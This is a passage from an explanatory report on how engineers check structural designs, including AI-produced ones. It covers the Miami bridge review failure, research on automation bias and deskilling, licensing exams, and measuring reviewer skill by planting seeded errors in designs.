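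The reviewing engineer told investigators that he had suggested analysing the nodes at the beginning, but that he and the designer had not agreed on the budget and time for it. ENR reported that he also told investigators from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, that the small fee had limited the scope. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the explanation "disingenuous and unconscionable", because the state required an independent review of everything. FIGG had never authorised anything less than a full review.

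A larger fee might not have saved the bridge. The reviewer could have analysed the nodes and still made a mistake, and a firm that accepts $61,000 for a full review has a duty to do one or refuse the job. But the reviewer apparently left out the check knowingly rather than through inattention, so a warning about complacency or a better display of the results would not have helped.

The check on the reviewing firm's qualifications also failed. Florida's transport department listed Louis Berger among the firms qualified to review complex concrete bridges. The department told investigators that the listing was a "technical error" on its website and that the firm was not allowed to review the project, according to CBS News' *NTSB To Hold Meeting On Cause Of FIU Bridge Collapse*.

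Time pressure returned just before the collapse. Cracks had grown at the node, and FIGG decided to retighten the steel rods inside one of the members. On the morning of March 15, its engineers presented this plan and told the other organisations that the cracks were not a safety concern. A crew was retightening the rods when the bridge fell. The NTSB found that FIGG should have had the plan independently reviewed first.

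Landsberg also criticised everyone else involved for reasoning that, in his words, "if the EOR says it's OK, it must be OK". The EOR is the engineer of record, who seals the design. His criticism complicates the case for making a named engineer answer for the design. Giving one engineer responsibility did not stop that engineer from being wrong, and it may have given the contractor, inspectors, university and state a reason to keep the road open.

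### Who should hire the checker

Louis Berger was a separate organisation from FIGG, as Britain requires for checks on its highest category of highway structure. But FIGG chose Louis Berger, negotiated its fee and agreed its schedule. A reviewer in that position has to ask the firm whose work it is criticising for any extra money, and may hope to work for it again.

In Germany, the designer neither appoints the checker nor sets the fee, so a designer couldn't bargain the price down by nearly half as FIGG did. The model ordinance behind the German states' rules describes two kinds of checker. A *Prüfingenieur*, or proof engineer, checks structural designs for the building authority, while a *Prüfsachverständiger* does similar work for the building's owner. Fees for both follow an official scale based on the structure's value and difficulty, and in practice the owner pays either way. The details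 vary between states.

A fixed fee scale doesn't reward care, however. A proof engineer who earns the same fee for 50 hours of checking as for 100 has a reason to stop early, like any firm on a fixed price. Checkers who work for the owner may also worry that a reputation for delaying projects will lose them their next commission. Having an authority assign the work avoids this problem, but the authority has to notice if a checker is careless.

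Conclusive evidence on which design review system works best is scarce. Brehm and colleagues observe that countries' systems differ in effectiveness and susceptibility to error, but the successful reviews they describe don't show how the systems rank. The argument for the German arrangement is based on incentives and on cases such as the one in Miami.

Owners elsewhere can copy part of it without waiting for a change in the law. They can hire the reviewer themselves, pay for a stated number of hours and list in the contract which calculations the reviewer must produce. For the Miami bridge, that list would have included the reviewer's own figure for the load on every node at each stage of construction. The owner could then have noticed that the figures were missing, even without understanding them.

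## How engineers learn to check and keep the skill

Paying for more hours of review helps only if reviewers know how to check a design. Engineers have mostly learned to check by doing calculations themselves and having a senior colleague find the mistakes. If AI does the calculations, engineers could lose much of that practice.

### Checking a column

Suppose an AI agent has designed a steel column on the ground storey of a three-storey office. The column supports 45 square metres of the roof and of each of the two floors above it. According to the brief, the floors carry 8 kilonewtons per square metre, of which 3 come from people and furniture, and the roof carries 5. The agent calculates a force of 585 kilonewtons in the column.

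A good checker makes an estimate from the brief before reading the calculation. Each of the two floors adds 45 × 8 = 360 kilonewtons and the roof adds 45 × 5 = 225, so the column should carry about 945. The agent's figure of 585 is too low by 360, the load from one floor.

The checker then follows the load from slab to beams to column to foundation. Either the model leaves out a floor's load, or the beams of one floor rest on something other than this column. To find out which, the checker compares the total force at the foundations with the weight of the whole building. If they match, the load has gone to the wrong place, and if the force is too small, some load is missing. The checker also looks at units at this stage. If the agent enters a 500-kilogram cladding panel as 500 newtons, the panel is about ten times too light, but the error is too small compared with the floor loads to show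 up in the estimate.

Next, the checker changes one input and predicts the effect. Doubling the load from people and furniture on the upper floor should add 45 × 3 = 135 kilonewtons to the column. If the force stays at 585 kilonewtons, the upper floor's load isn't reaching the column.

The checker waits until then to read the details, such as the grade of steel, the bolts and the length over which the column could buckle. This reading still matters because a rough estimate would not reveal a wrong bolt, but checking the bolts does little good if they were sized for the wrong force.

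Savoie and Frey's catapult experiment supports changing one input at a time. There is less evidence that engineers can be taught the whole checking routine, or that they keep using it once the software has been right for months.

### Training with a machine that fails

Letting people experience a machine's mistakes seems to work better than warning them that it can make mistakes. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, recruited 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system, and later excluded one for not following instructions. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could look up the readings they needed to check each diagnosis.

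The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. During training, half of them also saw it miss two of ten faults, while the other half saw it catch all ten. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid missed the 10th and 13th faults and misdiagnosed the 14th.

At the 10th fault, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning missed the problem, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail. By the 13th fault the gap had almost gone (22% against 18%), probably because the first group had learned from the earlier failure.

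The training did not make students noticeably less likely to follow wrong advice. When the diagnosis for the 14th fault was wrong, 74% ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. A fifth of these students had looked up every reading they needed to tell that the diagnosis was wrong. The students who avoided the mistake had looked up an average of 89% of the relevant readings over the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who ordered the wrong repair.

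In an earlier experiment, Manzey's group trained people with an aid that gave wrong diagnoses instead of one that missed faults. According to Bahner and colleagues, these people later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch more closely for faults the aid had failed to report. People seem to learn to distrust the particular function that failed. Training for design reviewers should therefore include some designs in which the software misses a problem and others in which it recommends something wrong.

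*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias. That conclusion is compatible with the results above if training reduces some errors for a while. Bahner and colleagues tested the students on the same day they trained them, but an engineer might go months before encountering the next serious error.

### Answering before seeing the machine's answer

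A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that interrupts quick judgement and makes a person think. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as aviation and medicine, where a doctor might have to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. Another example is asking an engineer for an estimate before showing the software's answer.

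In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three such steps on 199 online workers in the United States. The workers looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient that contained the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI system identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first and could then revise their answer, some had to click a button to see the suggestion, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it.

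| Share who picked the right ingredient to remove | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing steps more than tripled the share of right answers, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that people with a forcing step did roughly 5 percentage points worse when the AI was right. Forcing steps could still be worthwhile in engineering, where a missed error usually does far more harm than an unnecessary query.

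The experiment is weaker evidence that answering first in particular helps, because the three steps did not differ significantly. Making people wait may have worked as well as making them commit to an answer. The wait added 30 seconds per question, which is little compared with the time it takes to review a building design.

People rated the systems with forcing steps as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64 with explanations alone). When the AI was wrong, they did best with the systems they liked and trusted least. The forcing steps mostly helped people who enjoy thinking hard, who also liked those steps less. A firm that asks its engineers which review software they prefer could easily choose the one that helps them least.

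Later results are mixed. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which guided reflection, combined with explanations, reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy in predicting diabetes. But the experts who judged tumour samples in *Stuck on Suggestions* also gave their own answers before seeing the AI system's estimate, and they still moved about halfway towards it on average. They moved whether this made their answers better or worse, and the estimate's influence was stronger under time pressure.

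Splitting the difference makes no sense for a beam, though it can be sensible with two rough estimates of a tumour. An engineer who calculated 216 kilonewton-metres for the file store beam, saw the software's 144 and settled on 180 would still have a beam about 17% too weak. The gap means that somebody used a wrong number, and the engineer has to find it. So a firm that asks for an estimate first should also ask engineers to explain any large difference before they approve the design.

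### What juniors learn from doing the calculations

To make a useful estimate, an engineer needs some idea of what a reasonable answer looks like. Prevatt (2026), in *AI Use in Structural Engineering Practice, and the Preservation of Engineering Judgment*, argues that engineers develop this judgement by staying with problems over time. Young engineers work through calculations and details, take responsibility for them, and see what happens when site conditions differ from their assumptions. Prevatt, a structural engineer who teaches at the University of Florida, thinks that before AI arrived, the profession had already begun to weaken this process by dividing work into separate tasks and rewarding correct procedure.

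AI would take the division further. A junior who receives a finished calculation, checks one part and passes it on may never find out how the building performed. The firm keeps the drawings and calculations, but nobody there gains the experience. Prevatt warns that firms may not notice the loss for years, because each project can look adequate on its own.

The essay is an argument without measurements. Its main example is housing in tornado-prone parts of the United States. After a tornado hit Lubbock, Texas, in 1970, researchers found practical ways to make houses more resistant, but model building codes and ordinary builders have not systematically adopted them, and similar damage recurs. This shows that a profession can fail to use what it knows. The example is weak evidence about AI, since the failure began decades earlier and probably had more to do with codes and costs than with how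 junior engineers spend their time.

People interviewed by the ACEC Research Institute had similar worries. Engineering leaders said juniors traditionally develop judgement through repetitive calculations, checking drawings and looking up standards, all of which AI can now partly do. One public owner of infrastructure thought the greatest long-term risk was "professionals losing the expertise required to identify inaccuracies", rather than the inaccuracies themselves.

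The same interviews also give grounds for optimism, because participants expected AI to take over routine work and leave engineers more time to define problems, coordinate with other disciplines and exercise judgement. On this view, an engineer learns very little from designing a two-hundredth floor beam and would spend the time better on site or comparing different structures. Much depends on whether firms use the saved hours that way, since a firm paid a fixed fee has a reason to keep the savings as profit instead.

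AI might also supply the practice. A program could give a junior twenty column designs in an afternoon, some with a floor missing, and explain each error the junior overlooked. A junior might otherwise take years to come across that many mistakes. There is some evidence that AI can teach well. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2025 randomised trial by Kestin and colleagues in which AI tutoring outperformed active learning in a classroom. However, practice designs can't show a junior how a real building ages, which is a large part of what Prevatt wants engineers to learn.

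### Whether doctors lost skill after using AI

No published study seems to have measured skill loss among practising engineers who use AI. The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

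*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets out the objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas they have, and the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking. Neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, though both would be expected to fall if doctors had lost skill.

Two other studies found no decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after losing it. These results are also statistically consistent with a fall to about 23%, so they make a large loss less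 likely but don't rule out a moderate one.

The seven less experienced doctors raised their detection rate from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, which was not significantly above their starting rate once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. AI helped these doctors find polyps while they used it, but it did not clearly teach them to find more without it.

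Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied 4,712 examinations over three years at a single centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at it kept improving.

On balance, these studies don't show that experienced people quickly lose a skill by using AI. They cover a visual task in which doctors still do the whole examination themselves. An engineer who stops doing calculations altogether loses more practice than those doctors do. Having operators regularly work by hand, as Bainbridge suggested, is an easy precaution, though none of these studies tested it.

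### People who learn with AI from the start

The risk looks greater for people who have not yet learned the skill. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 354 people to solve fraction problems with or without an AI assistant that gave answers on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning. People who had used it did worse on the next three problems and gave up more readily. The effect appeared within one short session, so it may have more to do with motivation than with lost ability.

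Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment on a skill closer to checking. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), programmers who had access to AI learned an unfamiliar code library less well. *Brainrot* (2026) reports that they were weaker at understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs, especially if they used AI passively, and that they saved no significant time. Reviewers of machine-generated code need to be able to read code and find bugs.

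The effect of AI on learning depends on the kind of help it gives. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues in school mathematics. Students with unrestricted AI did better than other students during practice but worse once they had to work alone. A version that guided students through the problems largely avoided this harm.

A manager can't use work done with AI to judge how much a junior engineer has learned. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. The help didn't necessarily cause that gap, because people who were worse at the puzzles may have been more likely to ask. But those who used AI scored higher with it than they later did alone, so their assisted scores overstated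 how well they could work without it.

### AI in structural design courses

Engineering teachers have begun to give students AI and study how they use it. For *Student Use of Generative AI in Structural Engineering*, Swenty, Dymond and colleagues (2026) set problems for 194 students at two American universities in the autumn of 2025. The students worked through the problems by hand and then, about a week later, with an AI tool of their choice. They did better with AI on three of the four topics. Only 20% to 29% correctly found one property of a beam's cross-section by hand, while more than half did with AI.

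On most steps, the 22 students in the concrete design course were right nearly 90% of the time with AI, compared with 61% to 83% by hand. But only about two of them (9%) gave the right *effective depth*, the distance from the compressed face of a concrete beam to the centre of its steel bars. The students could have compared this basic dimension with their own work from the week before. Swenty and colleagues don't know why so few got it right, though they suspect that the students made wrong assumptions.

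When students were asked how they knew the AI's answer was correct, 40% of those in the second year said they had trusted it, compared with 27% of those in the fourth-year course. Nearly half of the fourth-year students had checked by hand. This plausibly suggests that training helps, but the 27% is only about six of 22 students. The work also counted only for extra credit, so students had little reason to check. Swenty and colleagues conclude that most students did not check the output, which is hard to reconcile with the 40% figure because the other answers all described some kind of check.

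In *Student Successes and Struggles when Adopting Text-based AI Activities*, Solnosky (2026) describes using AI in two courses that teach steel design at Pennsylvania State University. Of 38 future structural engineers, 34 took part in the study, but only 19 of 60 students from other building disciplines did. In one assignment, the students solved analysis problems both by hand and with AI. Solnosky traced none of their errors to the AI, and no student relied on it alone when its answer differed from their own.

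The students were less careful in an open-ended task, where they had to replace part of an inadequate floor and list the advantages and disadvantages of their ideas. They accepted illogical or irrelevant points from the AI. In the analysis problems they could compare the AI's number with their own, but they had nothing similar to check the list against. Many also failed to notice which edition of a design standard the AI was using. Future structural engineers often said that working by hand would have been faster.

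*Scaffolding the Transition from Student to Engineer* (Monroe, Scheideler and Diamond, 2026) describes a final-year design course at Dartmouth College with about 120 students in 24 teams. The students used AI to list what could go wrong with their projects and compared the results with their own analysis. They also discussed a case based on NSPE's ruling about Engineer A. They had to disclose their use of AI and certify their reports.

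One team learned from the AI about medical device safety standards that the team had overlooked, then confirmed them in library databases. Another team's plan included safety tasks that were impossible on its budget. Several teams found that the AI had invented technical standards. One student concluded, "I have to actually know enough to check it." Instructors returned some midterm drafts because of invented references, and noticed no unverified AI output in the final reports.

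That improvement is encouraging, but the course had no comparison group, and students may only have become better at hiding what they hadn't checked. Newer AI systems cite fewer nonexistent standards and read drawings better than those the students used. This makes them more useful, but teachers have fewer obvious mistakes to show students when persuading them that checking matters.

### What firms and professional bodies teach

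Professional bodies have so far mostly told engineers what their checks must achieve. IStructE says who must check, and North Carolina's board says that engineers must be able to reproduce an output. These requirements don't cover how to find errors. The ACEC Research Institute advises firms to keep mentoring juniors, give them supervised technical work and train engineers throughout their careers to evaluate AI output critically. It doesn't specify which calculations juniors should still do by hand.

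Solnosky recommends that university teachers demonstrate AI answers that mix right and wrong material, have students compare several AI tools, and accept no AI answer that the student hasn't checked. He warns that students may lose the motivation to master the basics if they start using AI too early. These are sensible lessons from two courses, but he did not compare them with another way of teaching.

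Nobody seems to have published a test of whether any of this training helps practising engineers find more errors. A large firm could run one at little expense by giving half of its junior engineers a talk about AI's mistakes and the other half an afternoon with designs that contain planted errors, then asking both groups to review new designs three months later. The new designs would need different errors from those in the training, because Bahner and colleagues' students became more careful only about the kind of failure they had already seen.

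## How a reviewer's competence can be measured

Such a trial would need a way to score reviewers. A firm also needs one to decide who may sign off machine-generated designs. The usual evidence of competence is a degree, an examination, years of practice and references, roughly what the American model law requires for a licence. A more direct method is to give engineers designs that contain known errors and count how many they find.

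The usual evidence of a reviewer's competence, such as knowledge, experience and references, has some value. In Savoie and Frey's catapult experiment, engineers who understood the device better were more likely to find the hidden mistake. But experience made no difference to how well engineers recognised a safe beam at a glance, and people who give references can rarely say how many errors a reviewer missed, because nobody has counted them.

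### What licensing examinations test

Many American structural engineers qualify by passing an examination with 80 questions and a nine-hour time limit. NCEES's *Principles and Practice of Engineering Examination Civil–Structural CBT Exam Specifications* (2023) allots 26 to 39 questions to the design of parts such as beams and foundations, 17 to 26 to forces and deflections, 12 to 18 to loads and 10 to 15 to materials. It does not list checking another engineer's design as a topic. The closest topic is "submittals", the documents a contractor sends to the engineer for approval, such as the fabricator's drawings in the Hyatt Regency case. Submittals share five to eight questions with formwork, site safety and other subjects.

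A question on loads could still ask candidates to find the error in a faulty calculation, but a candidate could pass the examination without ever finding an error in someone else's work. According to NCEES, 62% of the 1,624 first-time candidates in the first half of 2026 passed. Passing shows that they could solve enough design problems, which reviewers also need to do, but it is weak evidence of how many errors they would catch.

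Dekle (2026), in *Notice of Future Changes to NCEES Exams and Supporting Materials*, told licensing boards that the civil examinations would switch to newer design standards in April 2027 but keep their current topics. NCEES usually revises the topics every five to seven years, so the next revision is likely between 2029 and 2031.

In Britain, IStructE's *Chartered Membership exam* gives candidates seven hours to answer one question. They propose two structures for a client's brief, choose one and explain why, and suggest changes to the brief that would save material. They then produce calculations, drawings and a construction method statement. This tests judgement more thoroughly than 80 short questions can, but candidates judge only their own schemes. IStructE's *Incorporated-Membership exam*, for a different grade of member, starts from a chartered engineer's proposed solution. Candidates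 still earn their marks for their own appraisal, calculations and drawings.

British candidates also have an interview. An AI working group reported in the Engineering Council's *Close-out Report and Recommendations* (2025) that most members of its registration subgroup considered the interview a crucial safeguard, because trained assessors quickly notice gaps in a candidate's knowledge. The Engineering Council, which sets the standards for professional engineers in Britain, is redrafting them and plans a public consultation in early 2027. The working group advised against naming AI in the standards because the wording would soon be outdated. A requirement to show skill at finding errors in designs the candidate did not produce would avoid that problem, because it would apply whether a person or a machine produced them.

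Japan already tests people on reviewing. *構造計算適合性判定に関する講習会の演習について*, from the land ministry (MLIT), describes an exercise for the engineers who check other firms' structural calculations. The ministry reasoned that computers seldom make arithmetic mistakes but that people had entered wrong data or modelled buildings wrongly. It therefore gave the checkers calculations and drawings and asked them to say whether there was a problem, what it was and what had caused it. Among other things, the markers looked for whether a checker noticed and could explain loads that were smaller than usual, a problem very close to the error in the file store beam.

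Japan's test for building-law examiners is less realistic. In MLIT's *考査B（令和6年）* (2024), candidates judge whether an architectural office's outline designs comply with the law. The test lists the 17 items to examine in the first two designs and states that the figures in the written summaries match the drawings. Someone reviewing a real design has to decide what to examine and can't assume that the documents agree.

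### Detection and false alarms in one number

A *seeded error* is an error that a tester plants in a design to see whether a reviewer finds it. The tester gives the reviewer the design and the brief, then compares the reviewer's comments with the list of planted errors to calculate the detection rate and false alarm rate.

Two reviewers who both find 80% of the errors can differ greatly in skill if one raises false alarms on 10% of the correct items and the other on 40%. Psychologists combine the two rates into a measure of *sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

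d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into the number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80%, −0.25 for 40% and −1.28 for 10%. The first reviewer's sensitivity is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1, and the second's is 0.84 + 0.25, or about 1.1.

The formula is based on the assumption that a reviewer feels some suspicion about each item in a design. Wrong items arouse more suspicion on average, and d′ is the difference between the average for wrong items and the average for right ones. The reviewer objects to an item when suspicion passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more errors and causes more false alarms, but it doesn't make the reviewer better at telling wrong items from right ones. The table shows the share of errors each reviewer would find if all had the same false alarm rate.

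| Sensitivity (d′) | Errors found with 10% false alarms | Errors found with 40% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 80% | 97% |
| 1.1 | 43% | 80% |

The programmers who judged AI-written assertions had a detection rate of 49% and a false alarm rate of 26%, which together give a sensitivity of only about 0.6.

The false alarm rate is harder to measure in a design than in a set of ten assertions. The tester has to decide what counts as an item, perhaps every load, member size and connection. A sensible question about a correct but unclear note shouldn't count as a false alarm. The reviewer may also find an error that the tester didn't know about, so someone has to investigate each apparent false alarm before counting it.

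### How many errors a test needs

Suppose a firm wants its reviewers to find more than 60% of errors. A test with ten seeded errors could easily mislead the firm. An engineer who finds 80% of errors in the long run would find six or fewer about one time in eight, and one who finds only 60% would find eight or more about one time in six.

The number of errors the firm needs is roughly

n = [(1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.8 − 0.6)]² ≈ 42

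The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test with a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives the firm an 80% chance of detecting that the engineer is better than the standard. Showing that someone who finds 80% of errors is better than a 70% standard would take about 150 errors. Even 42 errors give only a rough score, since a reviewer who finds 34 of them (81%) could plausibly have a long-run detection rate from 67% to 90%.

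A test of this size is practical as an examination. Seven designs with six errors each, at 40 minutes per design, would take less than five hours. The firm should probably use more than seven designs, though, because the formula assumes that the reviewer catches or misses each error independently, and a reviewer who misreads the brief may miss several errors in the same design.

The firm would also need about 42 errors of each kind that it wants to score separately. Separate scores matter because the checkers in Stewart and Melchers' research programme were much worse at noticing missing steps than wrong ones. A reviewer who never notices that something is missing could still get a good overall score.

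### Estimating what two reviewers missed

A firm can also learn something about a reviewer's competence from real designs, where nobody knows how many errors there are. Two engineers review the same design independently, and the firm compares their lists of errors. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking some fish and counting how many of those turn up in a second catch.

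If one reviewer finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, the second reviewer has found half of the errors that the first found. If the second reviewer also found half of all the errors, the total is 20 (12 × 10 / 6). Together they have found 16 (12 + 10 − 6), so about four remain. Each reviewer can then be scored against the estimated total, 12 out of 20 for the first and 10 out of 20 for the second.

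The estimate assumes that the reviewers are independent, meaning that the second is as likely to find an error the first one found as an error the first one missed. Usually some errors are easier for everybody to find. In the earlier example, a design has 75 easy errors, of which each check misses 10%, and 25 hard ones, of which each misses 90%. Each check finds 70 errors, and 61 are on both lists. The estimated total is 70 × 70 / 61, or about 80, and the two checks have found 79 between them. The firm would conclude that one error remained when there were 21.

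Conferring also makes the estimate too low, because it puts the same errors on both lists. Dividing the work makes it too high. If one reviewer concentrates on loads and finds 12 errors, and the other concentrates on connections and finds 10, with only 2 in common, the formula gives a total of 60 errors. An error that neither could see, such as a brief that is out of date, doesn't affect the estimate. A high estimate of the remaining errors is therefore a good reason to review the design again, at least if the reviewers checked the same things, but a low one is weak evidence that the design is safe.

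The method also needs many errors. If 3% of a firm's 1,000 designs contain a serious error and a second engineer reviews one design in twenty, the 50 designs that both engineers review would contain only one or two serious errors. The firm could score its reviewers on common minor errors this way, but to score them on rare serious ones it would have to plant some.

### An examination with AI solutions to criticise

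Rape (2026), in *Evaluating Student Concept Mastery through Critical Analysis of AI-Generated Engineering Mechanics Solutions*, tried something similar with 24 students in a strength of materials course at Pennsylvania State University. Each of two exams had two ordinary problems and two solutions written by an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Rape had asked the model to include errors in some solutions, and didn't tell the students how correct each one was. The students had to identify any errors, explain them and show the right approach. For each problem, half of the class reviewed an AI solution and the other half solved it themselves.

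The students averaged 21.15 out of 25 on the AI solutions and 19.10 on the ordinary problems. They scored higher with an AI solution on seven of the eight problems. The exception was a problem about the greatest stress in a metal bar with a hole, where they averaged 18.00 with the AI solution and 21.25 without it. Stress concentrates around a hole, so an engineer has to multiply the average stress by a factor from a chart. The AI solution left this step out, and Rape judged it fundamentally flawed.

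This fits the evidence that people are bad at noticing missing steps, but it comes from one problem with 12 students in each group. A difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in 12, and it stands out partly because it was the only exception among eight. Rape describes the study as work in progress and plans to collect more data.

The higher average doesn't show that reviewing is easier than designing, because Rape marked the two kinds of question differently. A student who couldn't start an ordinary problem could still earn marks by commenting on a solution. The marking scheme also combined missed errors and wrongly identified ones in a single mark, so nobody can calculate the students' sensitivity from that mark.

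The answer key for such a test needs careful checking too. For a problem about two rods, the model listed the errors it had supposedly included. The first was a moment equation with every sign reversed, which doesn't change the answer. The second was a wrong formula for the area of the rods. According to the model's list, this made the stresses about 1.27 times too large, but it makes them about 21% too small. Rape graded the answers himself, but a tester who relied on the model's list could penalise the students who understood the problem best.

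For licensing, it would be more useful to know whether the students who did well on ordinary problems also did well at finding errors. If they did, today's examinations would be better evidence of review skill than their topics suggest. Rape's study reports only class averages, which don't show this, but NCEES could find out with little extra work. According to NCEES's *Structural Buildings Depth—Vertical Forces (Gravity/Other) and Incidental Lateral Exam Specifications* (2026), its harder examination for structural engineers will include some unscored trial questions from April 2027. Some of those could present a flawed design and ask candidates to find the error.

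### False guns in airport luggage

Airports have long used seeding on a large scale. Their X-ray machines occasionally add an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag. QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* describes a regulated British programme that the company has supported for more than 20 years.

The most informative data come from a European airport where 728 security officers saw about 1.2 million false images of threats between 2015 and 2019. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) reports that software added an image to 2.9% of bags. An officer who suspected a threat pressed a button and immediately learned whether it was a false image. If it was, the officer had to examine the bag again without it.

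Scores on the false images predicted how well officers did when testers tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers found the item in 79% of these tests, and an officer who scored one standard deviation above average on the false images would be expected to find it in roughly 85%. But officers generally found false images more often than real items, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that an officer would catch 90% of real threats. Buser and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found a moderate link in one set of data and none in another.

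To rank the officers, Buser and colleagues measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. A reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression, required an average of 125 images per officer. Reaching 0.8, the minimum they recommend when a score has consequences such as compulsory retraining, required 214, and reaching 0.9 required 481. These numbers are higher than 42 because telling apart many people of similar ability is harder than comparing one good reviewer with a much lower standard.

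The ranking also became less reliable over the four years. As average scores rose above 90%, the officers' results bunched together near the top, and by the last six months the test needed 189 images to reach a reliability of 0.7. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officers had become better at finding threats or had learned to recognise the images.

Seeding might also improve detection directly, by making rare targets seem less rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, with students who searched screens of letters for a rare target. In one experiment, adding screens with a known target raised the share of other targets found from 68% to 76%, without a detectable increase in false alarms.

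The benefit didn't extend to things the researchers never seeded. When students had to look for both a T and an O, but only one of the letters was ever seeded, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter seeded most often. A drawing is far more complicated than a screen of letters, but engineers at a firm that plants only arithmetic slips might likewise learn to find those slips and still overlook a file store designed for an office load.

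### Planting errors in a design office

A design office could copy the airports' method, but it would have to make its seeded errors realistic. If someone changed the file store's load from 5 to 2 kilonewtons per square metre on only one page, the beam would still be sized for a moment of 216 kilonewton-metres, and a reviewer could notice the mismatch without asking what the room was for. A better method is to change the input and have the software redesign the beam, so that every later figure is consistent with the wrong load. AI agents make this easy. The office could base its errors on mistakes that agents have made, such as the missing loads in Geng and colleagues' failed runs.

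Reviewers could game the test by comparing the file with an earlier version, warning each other about the planted errors, or objecting to everything if the firm rewards only detection. Counting false alarms discourages objecting to everything. Changing the errors often helps against the other two tactics, though the airport replaced at least a tenth of its images each year and still couldn't rule out that officers recognised them.

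Trust may be harder to keep. Bainbridge worried that operators would stop trusting a computer that failed on purpose, and engineers may resent a manager who plants mistakes in their work. The airport's officers knew about the false images, and a firm should likewise tell its reviewers about seeded errors. It should also be slow to punish anyone for a low score, because an engineer who meets one seeded error a week would need about ten months to reach 42 errors and more than four years to reach 214. A firm may also hesitate to seed errors because records of a reviewer missing half of them could be awkward evidence if a client later sued.

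The greatest danger is that a seeded error gets built. A reviewer who finds 80% of 42 errors misses about eight, and if those errors were in live drawings, the test could make a building unsafe. Airports don't have this problem because the false gun exists only on the screen. An engineering office can do something similar by putting the error in a copy, revealing it as soon as the review ends whether or not the reviewer found it, and having the reviewer return to the clean design before anyone seals it. Software can then reliably check the file for release against the clean original, because the seeded errors are already known, but a colleague could still send the seeded copy to a steel fabricator by mistake.

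Using finished projects removes that danger. A firm could plant errors in designs from its archive and give every reviewer a half-day test each year. But reviewers would know they were being tested and would probably take more care than usual. The test would measure how many errors they can find, which may be well above the number they find in ordinary work.
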